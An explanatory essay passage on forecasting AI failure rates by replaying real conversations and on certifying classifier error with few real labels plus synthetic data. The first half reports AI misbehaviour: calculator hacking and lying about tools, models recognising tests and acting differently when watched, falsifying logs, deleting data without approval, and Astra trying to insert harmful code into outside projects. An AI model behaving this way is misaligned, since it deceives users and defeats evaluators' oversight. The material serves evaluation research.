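Williams and colleagues compared replay with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, a set of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that the new model would fail as often as the previous one.

Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The challenging prompts predicted it in 7 (54%). Three of their six errors were ties on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts. The 13 cases come from only three releases, and a developer can't know before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

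Both methods use real messages, so this result is not evidence about synthetic tests. Someone picked the challenging prompts for being difficult, so their proportions are wrong. A random sample of ordinary messages doesn't have this problem.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results as failures per 100,000 replies.

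| Kind of failure | Previous model's rate | Replay forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

An error of a factor of 1.5 is weak evidence that replay forecasts well, because failure rates often change little between releases. Forecasts that reused the previous model's rates were also off by a median factor of about 1.5 across all 20 kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat these forecasts, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Their test scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures, so common failures count most. Compared with the previous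 model's rates, replay gained most on lying about tools and lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

Replay's forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast. But its forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 kinds of failure, including 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and underestimating a failure rate before a release is more dangerous than overestimating it.

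Williams and colleagues registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced it on 20 April, after improving their software but before looking at the live results. The forecasts in the table are therefore not quite pre-release predictions. The March forecasts did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The final ones beat the challenging prompts with p = 0.047, but only after the researchers had seen the results and corrected an error in the analysis, so they do not treat this as confirmation.

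### The miss on calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later replayed conversations with that model, their automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to catch it before the release. For GPT-5.4, replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A team relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

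To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations. Any gap between the failure rate in this replay and the live rate must come from the replay environment, since the model and the users are the same. Comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to openings from GPT-5.2's users isolates the effect of the change in users' messages. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

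The old openings represented the new conversations fairly well, which is encouraging for coverage. But real user messages are not enough to make a test realistic. The model's tools and software are also part of its input, and a replay that gets them wrong can miss a failure that no user message would reveal.

### Whether the model can recognise a test

A network that can distinguish real inputs from generated ones can behave well on one kind and badly on the other, as the program built from an image detector did. Language models can often tell real conversations from tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from live use or from a test. They also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test, and separately for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about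 how someone might grade or monitor the model.

| Source of conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
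| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Suppose a model behaved well whenever GPT-5.2 would label the conversation a test, and badly otherwise. It would misbehave in about 95% of live conversations, but in at most about 1% of cases in any of the test suites, which OpenAI describes as mostly synthetic. Scores on those suites would not reveal the problem, but replaying real conversations would, because the model would misbehave in about 95% of those too.

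The near-perfect detection relied largely on obvious signs of format that a person could also spot, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The small gap between replay and live use is more informative, but it shows only that one model with one set of instructions failed to separate them. A better detector might succeed. GPT-5.2 was also replaying conversations with GPT-5.2, whereas a new model would read earlier replies written by a different model, which could give it a further clue that the conversation is a replay.

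None of these figures shows that GPT-5.2 behaves differently when it recognises a test, but there is evidence that other models do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this awareness changed how often it misbehaved. On one set of alignment tests, such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases during training aimed only at capabilities.

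A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, where a model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% between that training and o3's release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead used probes of the activations in six models. In each model, a probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, which is well above chance but far below the near-perfect detection in the table.

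### Replaying work that depends on tools

An AI agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Replaying such a task on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues used a second language model to generate the tools' responses, much as customer simulators generate replies. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

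To measure realism, they showed a judge the real ending of a task and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. It did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical request could get an identical answer
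- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

The first of these aids helps less when the new model approaches the task differently from the old one. The simulator then has to invent more, which makes the replay more like an ordinary synthetic test.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

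Only the developer has the private conversations that replay needs, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats released. The researchers had each of three newer models answer 100,000 WildChat openings. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

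These forecasts are useful to an outside auditor, who would otherwise have no estimate of live failure rates, but averages hide large errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, in either direction. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Conversations this short give a model few chances to misuse a tool.

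Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the live one, even though the behaviour is new to GPT-5.1 and can't have come from the old replies in the openings. Auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought. In Williams and colleagues' study, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

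Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat openings to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with entirely synthetic conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. A synthetic test can therefore rank models almost the same way as a test that uses real openings, much as tests on synthetic images did for image classifiers. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mainly measure common faults rather than the rare and serious ones that Petri targets.

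### Later releases

OpenAI has kept using replay. Its GPT-5.5 system card (2026), a safety report released with the model, includes forecasts from conversations with GPT-5.4. By the time of the GPT-5.6 system card (2026), the replay software had changed so much that OpenAI could not compare those forecasts fairly with the live rates. It did replay GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the median error was again a factor of 1.5. For work inside the company, replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model.

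OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Among tasks where OpenAI found no such signs in either model, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

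That check can remove only the awareness of being tested that a model writes down. The news site Transformer noted that Astra writes less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than the figures indicate. OpenAI gives more weight to its realism test, in which the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, because the original traffic came from several models. Both figures suggest that Astra's replay was less convincing than GPT-5.2's replay of ordinary chats. Astra's lower number of flags is good evidence that it behaves better than Sol in replay, but weaker evidence that the difference will be as large in real use.

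### Rare failures, new uses and excluded conversations

Replay can't measure failures that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no failure. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million has about a 10% chance of including one. A product with a billion conversations would produce about 100. Replaying more conversations would eventually reveal such a failure if the openings of the recorded conversations can provoke it.

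Replaying more conversations does not cover those that the developer excludes. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Their main study also left out Codex. If excluded conversations made up 30% of use, an upper bound on the overall failure rate that assumed nothing about them would have to count them all as failures, which would add 30 percentage points. The failure rate in excluded conversations may well be similar to the rate elsewhere, but neither the replay nor the check after release measures it, because both exclude the same traffic.

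People may also use a new model in new ways, especially if it comes with new tools, and send messages unlike any of the old openings. Replaying recent conversations reduces this problem, but the good results for successive GPT-5 models do not show that replay would work after a large jump in capability. Replay also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how users react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

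OpenAI responds to these gaps by keeping hand-made tests and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model fail. The gaps are a good reason to write tests that look nothing like ordinary use. The rate of a failure in use is the frequency of the situation that provokes it multiplied by the chance that the model fails in that situation. A hand-made test can present a very rare situation a thousand times to estimate that chance, which replay cannot do, but it does not estimate how often the situation occurs.

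The UK's AI Security Institute ran one such test, placing Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Ordinary coding tasks would rarely have provoked these actions.

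Hand-made tests of severe failures are also easy for models to recognise, which can bias the result in either direction. Astra often considered that the institute's exercises might be simulated, and the institute did not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes that they are fake, the test overstates the danger. Tests by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, could instead have understated it. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

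## Combining many synthetic tests with a few real labels

Labelled real cases can reveal failures that no amount of generated data will show. If the medicine company had checked the contents of 300 randomly chosen packages, it would have found about 12 its classifier had misjudged, nearly all of them frozen. A hundred million simulated shipments contained no such case. But real labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to learn more from a few of them by adding synthetic data.

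### What real labels certify alone

Suppose a tester draws n real cases at random, labels them correctly and finds that the classifier made no mistakes. If the real error were e, the chance of this result would be (1 − e)ⁿ. The tester can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any e for which this chance is below 5%. With 59 cases, the upper limit on the real error is 5%, and with 300 it is 1%. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3/n.

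One mistake among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. To certify 1% despite one mistake, the tester needs 473 cases.

These limits hold for any classifier, including the adversarial one, without assumptions about smoothness or a generator. They require that the cases be drawn at random from actual use and that the developer did not use them to build or choose the classifier. If a team tries 20 candidates on the same cases and keeps one that made no mistakes, it needs about 600 cases to certify an error rate of at most 1%, because each candidate has a chance of passing by luck.

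### Rare regions need their own sample

A classifier can have a low average error and still fail on every case in one region. If 1% of real traffic comes from a region, a random sample of 300 contains about three cases from it, and 4.9% of such samples contain none. Even if the classifier gets all three right, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate within the region is 63%.

The tester must therefore sample that region separately. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% there takes 59 cases with no errors. Finding them means looking through about 5,900 real inputs, but only the 59 need labels. This works only if the tester can recognise the region from the inputs alone, for example by a temperature reading.

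Separate sampling also combines well with a simulator. Of the medicine company's first 1,000 packages, 37 had frozen. Suppose that, on a pharmacist's advice, the team changes its classifier to mark frozen packages as spoiled, and then opens all 37. Of these, 30 are spoiled and 7 are fit, so the new classifier misclassified 7. Its error rate on frozen packages is at most about 35%. Frozen packages make up at most 5.1% of shipments, so they add at most 1.8 percentage points to the real error. The simulator and the temperature readings limit the rest of the error to 0.18 points, as before.

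The total is about 2%, with at least 92% confidence, compared with 5.3% when the team had no labels. If the team had opened 37 random packages instead, it could not have certified less than about 7% at the same confidence, even if it had found no mistakes. The result holds only if the simulator's labels are right at the other temperatures and freezing is the only thing the simulator misses.

### Generated cases for small subgroups

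When a tester can't get more real cases from a small group, a generator trained on the whole test set can improve estimates for that group, as van Breugel and colleagues showed in 2023. The generator adds no new information, so the improvement depends on the assumption that features in the small group are related in much the same way as in the rest of the data. If they aren't, the estimate is stable but wrong.

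To measure the uncertainty, they trained several generators from different random starting points and tested the classifier on the output of each. Their interval is the mean result plus or minus two standard deviations. With five or ten generators, these intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real test set and contained the true performance more often. The idea of using several generators comes from van Breugel and colleagues' *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, where it helped most for minority classes and sparsely sampled parts of the data.

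The spread between generators reflects only differences in how they learned from the same real cases. If those cases include no frozen shipments, the generators will probably all leave them out, and their close agreement will produce a narrow interval.

The same method can estimate performance in a new population. The researchers trained seven models and a generator on US cancer records, then gave the generator the distribution of some features among UK patients and had it generate the rest. The estimated accuracies were off by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 25.8 for a test on US records. The method assumes that patients with the same values of the chosen features are otherwise alike in both countries. The researchers could check their estimates against labelled UK records, but a tester planning for a new country would not have such records.

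### Whether synthetic data can estimate the true error

Hoang Thanh and colleagues, in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, make a bolder claim. The rest of their title calls this "theoretically and practically doable". Their method, OSYN, starts with a small labelled real sample and divides the space of possible cases into areas, one around each real case. A generator produces many labelled cases, and each falls into the area of its nearest real neighbour. Within each area, OSYN keeps the generated cases with the highest value of

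loss on the generated case − |loss on the generated case − loss on its real neighbour|

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, this value is 1 when the classifier gets both the generated case and its real neighbour wrong, −1 when it gets only the real neighbour wrong, and 0 otherwise. The value never exceeds the loss on the real neighbour, so a mistake on a generated case raises it only if the classifier also gets the real neighbour wrong.

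The main theorem gives a lower bound on the real error:

real error ≥ (√(A − B + D) − √D)²

Here A is the average value of the generated cases that OSYN keeps, and B and D allow for chance. Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 500 real cases wrong, and OSYN keeps 50,000 generated cases spread equally over the 500 areas. Then A is at most 20%, and the real error is at least about 15% with 79% confidence. If the 500 real labels were a random sample, they alone would give a lower limit of about 18% at the same confidence.

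The bound does not explicitly depend on the number of real cases, which Hoang Thanh and colleagues call surprising, but B depends on the number of areas. With one area per real case, B is at least as large as the allowance that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives for an ordinary sample of the same size. Generating more cases makes D smaller but does not lower this minimum for B. The generated cases mainly change how much weight each real case receives.

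A lower bound on the error can justify rejecting a classifier, for example when a product needs an error below 5% and the bound is 11%. But a low bound can't certify that a classifier is good, because the true error may lie anywhere above it. In the paper's simulations, moving the generator away from the real distribution reduced the bound from 5.6% to 3.5%, while the true error stayed at about 7%. A tester who mistook the bound for an estimate would wrongly conclude that the error had fallen.

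The second theorem includes what the paper describes as an upper bound:

sum of (synthetic share of each area × real error rate in it) ≤ synthetic error + average difference in loss

The average difference compares generated and real cases in the same area. The left side weights each area by how often the generator produces it, so it gives no weight to areas the generator never reaches and does not equal the real error. For the medicine company's original classifier, the left side is 0.1% and the right side is about 0.3%, so the inequality holds, but the real error is 4.15%. Hoang Thanh and colleagues argue that the left side approaches the real error as the areas shrink. In this example, the left side and the real error still differ by a factor of about 40 even when each area is as small as possible, a single temperature. Hoang Thanh and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that OSYN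 lacks an upper bound.

Even the lower bound depends on coverage, because the theorem requires the number of generated cases in each area to follow the real probabilities. A million simulated shipments should therefore include about 50,000 frozen ones. OSYN estimates these probabilities from the generator. If the small real sample contained frozen packages that the classifier misjudged, no generated cases would fall in their areas, and the method would discard the mistakes that reveal the problem.

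The researchers tested eight classifiers on each of three data sets, which covered credit-card clients, a bank's marketing calls and people's incomes. All 24 lower bounds were below the true error, 21 of them by less than 3 percentage points. For one classifier on the bank data, the true error was 11.7%. OSYN gave a lower bound of 11.5%, while resampling the small real test set gave one of 35.0%.

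This comparison favours OSYN because the researchers deliberately made the small real test sets unrepresentative. The rarer label made up 40% of the test cases but only about 12% of the full bank data. A tester who knew the true shares could have corrected for this by reweighting. The researchers also trained the generator on the data they used to calculate the true error, which had more than 20,000 labelled records in each case, and a tester with that many labels would not need OSYN.

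In a further, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three types of generator on only the 500 test cases from the bank data. OSYN's lower bounds for three classifiers ranged from 7.0% to 9.3%, and the true errors ranged from 9.7% to 10.9%. The classifiers' unadjusted error on the generated cases was between 35% and 48%. OSYN can therefore give useful lower bounds even with a poor generator, at least on this data set.

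### Correcting machine labels on real inputs

Another way to reduce the number of human labels needed is to have a machine label many real inputs and have people check a small sample. Suppose a language model grades a classifier's answers on 10,000 real inputs and marks 3% as mistakes. People and the language model then both grade the classifier's answers on another 400 random real inputs. The people find 20 mistakes, or 5%, while the language model marks 12, or 3%. It misses 12 of the real mistakes and wrongly flags 4 correct answers.

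Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the small sample to correct the large one:

estimate = machine rate on the large sample + (human rate − machine rate on the small sample)

This gives 3% + (5% − 3%) = 5%. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the human–machine differences / 400 + variance of the machine labels / 10,000)

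which comes to about 2 percentage points. The interval is valid however bad the machine labels are, because the human labels measure their average mistake. Treating the machine labels as correct would have given 3% with a margin of only 0.3 points, a precise but wrong answer.

The gain in precision depends on how accurate the grader is. In this example, the 400 human labels alone would have given a margin of 2.1 points, so the 10,000 machine labels hardly helped. If the grader had missed only 8 mistakes and raised no false alarms, the correction would still be 2 points, but the margin would shrink to 1.4. Matching that margin with human labels alone would take about 900 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues report savings in human labels of 15% to 60% in six applications. For example, to establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, their method needed 189 human labels, compared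 with 449 for the usual approach.

With a poor grader, the corrected interval can be wider than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the machine labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to 1.9 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for deciding in advance how many human labels to collect, and warns that planners who treat predictions as true labels will collect too few. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cautions that the model supplying the machine labels must not be trained on the human-labelled cases used for the correction. Otherwise the correction underestimates the model's errors and the interval is too narrow.

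All 10,400 inputs in this example are real, and the correction works only because both samples come from the same distribution. Suppose the medicine company replaced the 10,000 real shipments with simulated ones and used a machine grader that never made a mistake. The grader would find that the original classifier misjudges 0.1% of the simulated shipments. If people then checked 400 real packages and found 17 classifier mistakes, the grader would find the same 17. The correction would be zero because it adjusts only for the grader's wrong labels, not for real inputs missing from the simulation. The formula would give 0.1%, plus or minus 0.06 points, when the real error is 4.15%.

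Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version for covariate shift. It could combine labelled synthetic cases with unlabelled real inputs, but only if the synthetic distribution covers all the real inputs and the tester knows the density ratio exactly.

Synthetic tests can still be useful for training the machine grader, which can use any data separate from the real samples. The medicine team could use its simulated shipments to predict the classifier's error rate at each temperature, then apply these predictions to 10,000 real temperature readings. If the predicted error rate for frozen packages were zero, the average prediction would be 0.15%. Correcting this with labels for 400 random real packages would raise the estimate to about 4.15%, with a margin of about 2 points. This estimate is right, but hardly more precise than one from the 400 labels alone, because nearly all the mistakes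 occur in conditions the simulator did not cover.

### Adding synthetic cases for a small extra risk

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, offer a method that allows the inputs to be synthetic too and assumes nothing about the generator. In exchange, the tester accepts a slightly higher risk of error. To certify that a classifier's real error is below 5%, for example, the tester runs three versions of the same statistical test:

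- a strict test on the real cases, which passes a bad classifier at most 5% of the time
- a loose test on the real cases, which passes one at most 7% of the time
- a pooled test on the real and synthetic cases together, with a nominal limit of 5%

The classifier is certified if it passes the strict test, or if it passes both the loose test and the pooled test. Since any classifier that passes the strict test also passes the loose one, every certified classifier has passed the loose test. The risk of a false certificate is therefore at most 7%, however misleading the synthetic data are. If the synthetic data closely resemble the real data, the risk is near 5%. In general, the risk is at most α + ε, where α is the strict limit and ε is the extra risk the tester accepts. Bashari and colleagues suggest setting ε to, for example, a fifth or half of α.

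Synthetic data saves a modest number of real cases when certifying an error rate. If the classifier makes no mistakes, the strict test requires 59 real cases and the loose test requires 52. The synthetic data can therefore affect the decision only when the tester has between 52 and 58 real cases, and it replaces at most seven real cases no matter how much of it is generated. Raising the permitted risk to 10% reduces the requirement to 45 real cases, a saving of 14.

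The method helps more when a few extra cases would make the difference between a useful answer and none. In one experiment, a program had to list possible labels for each photograph and include the right one at least 95% of the time. With only 15 real photographs per category, the standard method could guarantee this only by listing every label. The researchers added 1,000 images per category from the generator FLUX and accepted a lower guarantee of 93%. For categories where the generated images were informative, the lists included the right label close to 95% of the time, and this rate varied less between samples than it did for the standard method with a 93% guarantee and no generated images.

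For Siberian huskies, lists based on generated images alone included the right label only about 60% of the time, although the images looked good. The combined method avoided this problem because it also used real photographs. Another experiment used 10 real proteins and 1,000 synthetic ones to flag unreliable parts of predicted protein structures. For one protein, the combined method withheld judgement on about 48% of the structure, compared with 91% using the real proteins alone.

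### Why the extra risk is necessary

Proposition E.1 in Bashari and colleagues' paper shows that it is not worthwhile to seek a method that benefits from synthetic data and limits the risk to 5% for every possible generator. For any such method, there is another that relies only on the real cases and uses at least as much of the permitted risk, while exceeding 5% by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

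The reason is that "every possible generator" includes one whose output has nothing to do with reality. A tester could produce such output without knowing anything about the world and feed it into the method along with the real cases. The method's guarantee would still hold, but the only evidence behind it would be the real cases.

If an error-rate certificate's guarantee must hold for every generator and every real distribution, synthetic data can't improve a good classifier's chance of passing beyond what the real cases alone allow. For any fixed set of synthetic cases, the guarantee must hold for a generator that always produces exactly that set, so with that set as input, the method is an ordinary 5% test on the real cases. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about optimal tests, no 5% test gives a good classifier a better chance of passing than counting its mistakes, with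 a random draw to settle borderline counts.

Bashari and colleagues do not recommend ignoring synthetic data when it is plausibly somewhat similar to real data. A tester can benefit from it by accepting the extra risk or by excluding some generators, for example by limiting the density ratio and the uncovered mass.

### Testing whether synthetic data improve training

Real labels can also show whether a synthetic data set is worth training on. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) studies how to decide this with as few real test cases as possible. Tao, Xu and colleagues train one model on real data and another on the same real data plus the synthetic set, then compare them on new real cases. They regard a real test set as the "only reliable arbiter", because the simulator's output alone can't show whether training on it helps.

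Their direct test, taken from earlier work, resembles a bet. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the synthetic data help. Under one simple betting rule, the wealth grows by half whenever only the model with synthetic data is right, halves whenever only the other model is right, and otherwise stays the same. If the synthetic data don't help on average, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every case and stop once the wealth reaches 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough.

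This test can be slow when a few cases have very large differences in loss. Tao and colleagues therefore propose a faster test that looks for asymmetry between gains and losses. It assumes that synthetic data never make the model worse on average, and that if they don't help, gains and losses of any given size are equally likely. In experiments on classification, wireless scheduling and radio maps, the faster test identified useful synthetic data with substantially fewer real cases than the direct test.

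Assuming symmetry is risky when the generator misses a region. Suppose adding synthetic data reduces the loss by 1 on nine tenths of real cases and raises it by 9 on the remaining tenth, which the generator never produces. The average change is zero, but the differences are highly asymmetric, so the faster test may indicate that the synthetic data help. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result in the faster test doesn't imply one in the direct test. Even a positive result in the direct test establishes only that one model is better than another on average, not that the better model's error is low.

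### What an evaluator may state

The table gives the strongest statement that each kind of evidence supports. The word "real" refers to random draws from actual use.

| Evidence | Further assumptions | What the evaluator may state |
|---|---|---|
| Generated cases only | None | An interval for the error rate on this generator's output, and nothing about real error |
| Generated cases | Correct generated labels; known limits on the density ratio (C) and the uncovered mass (m) | Real error is at most C × synthetic error + m |
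| Generated cases and unlabelled real inputs | Correct generated labels; a complete list of missing regions | The same limit, with C and m estimated from the real inputs |
| The same, plus labelled real cases from each missing region | As above | A lower limit, if the classifier does well in those regions |
| 300 labelled real cases without a mistake | None | Real error is at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
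| 59 labelled real cases from one region without a mistake | None | The error rate in that region is at most 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Many real inputs with machine labels, some also with human labels | A grader that did not learn from the human-labelled cases | A corrected estimate of real error, with its margin |
| A few labelled real cases and many generated ones, combined by Bashari and colleagues' method | None | Real error is below the chosen limit, with the accepted extra risk included in the stated confidence |
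| A few labelled real cases and many generated ones, combined by OSYN | A generator that produces each area as often as it occurs in reality | Real error is at least a certain amount |

An evaluator should also state which real cases the sample represents. If the medicine company checks 300 random packages in July and finds no mistakes, it can certify an error rate of at most 1% for July, but not for January, when packages freeze.
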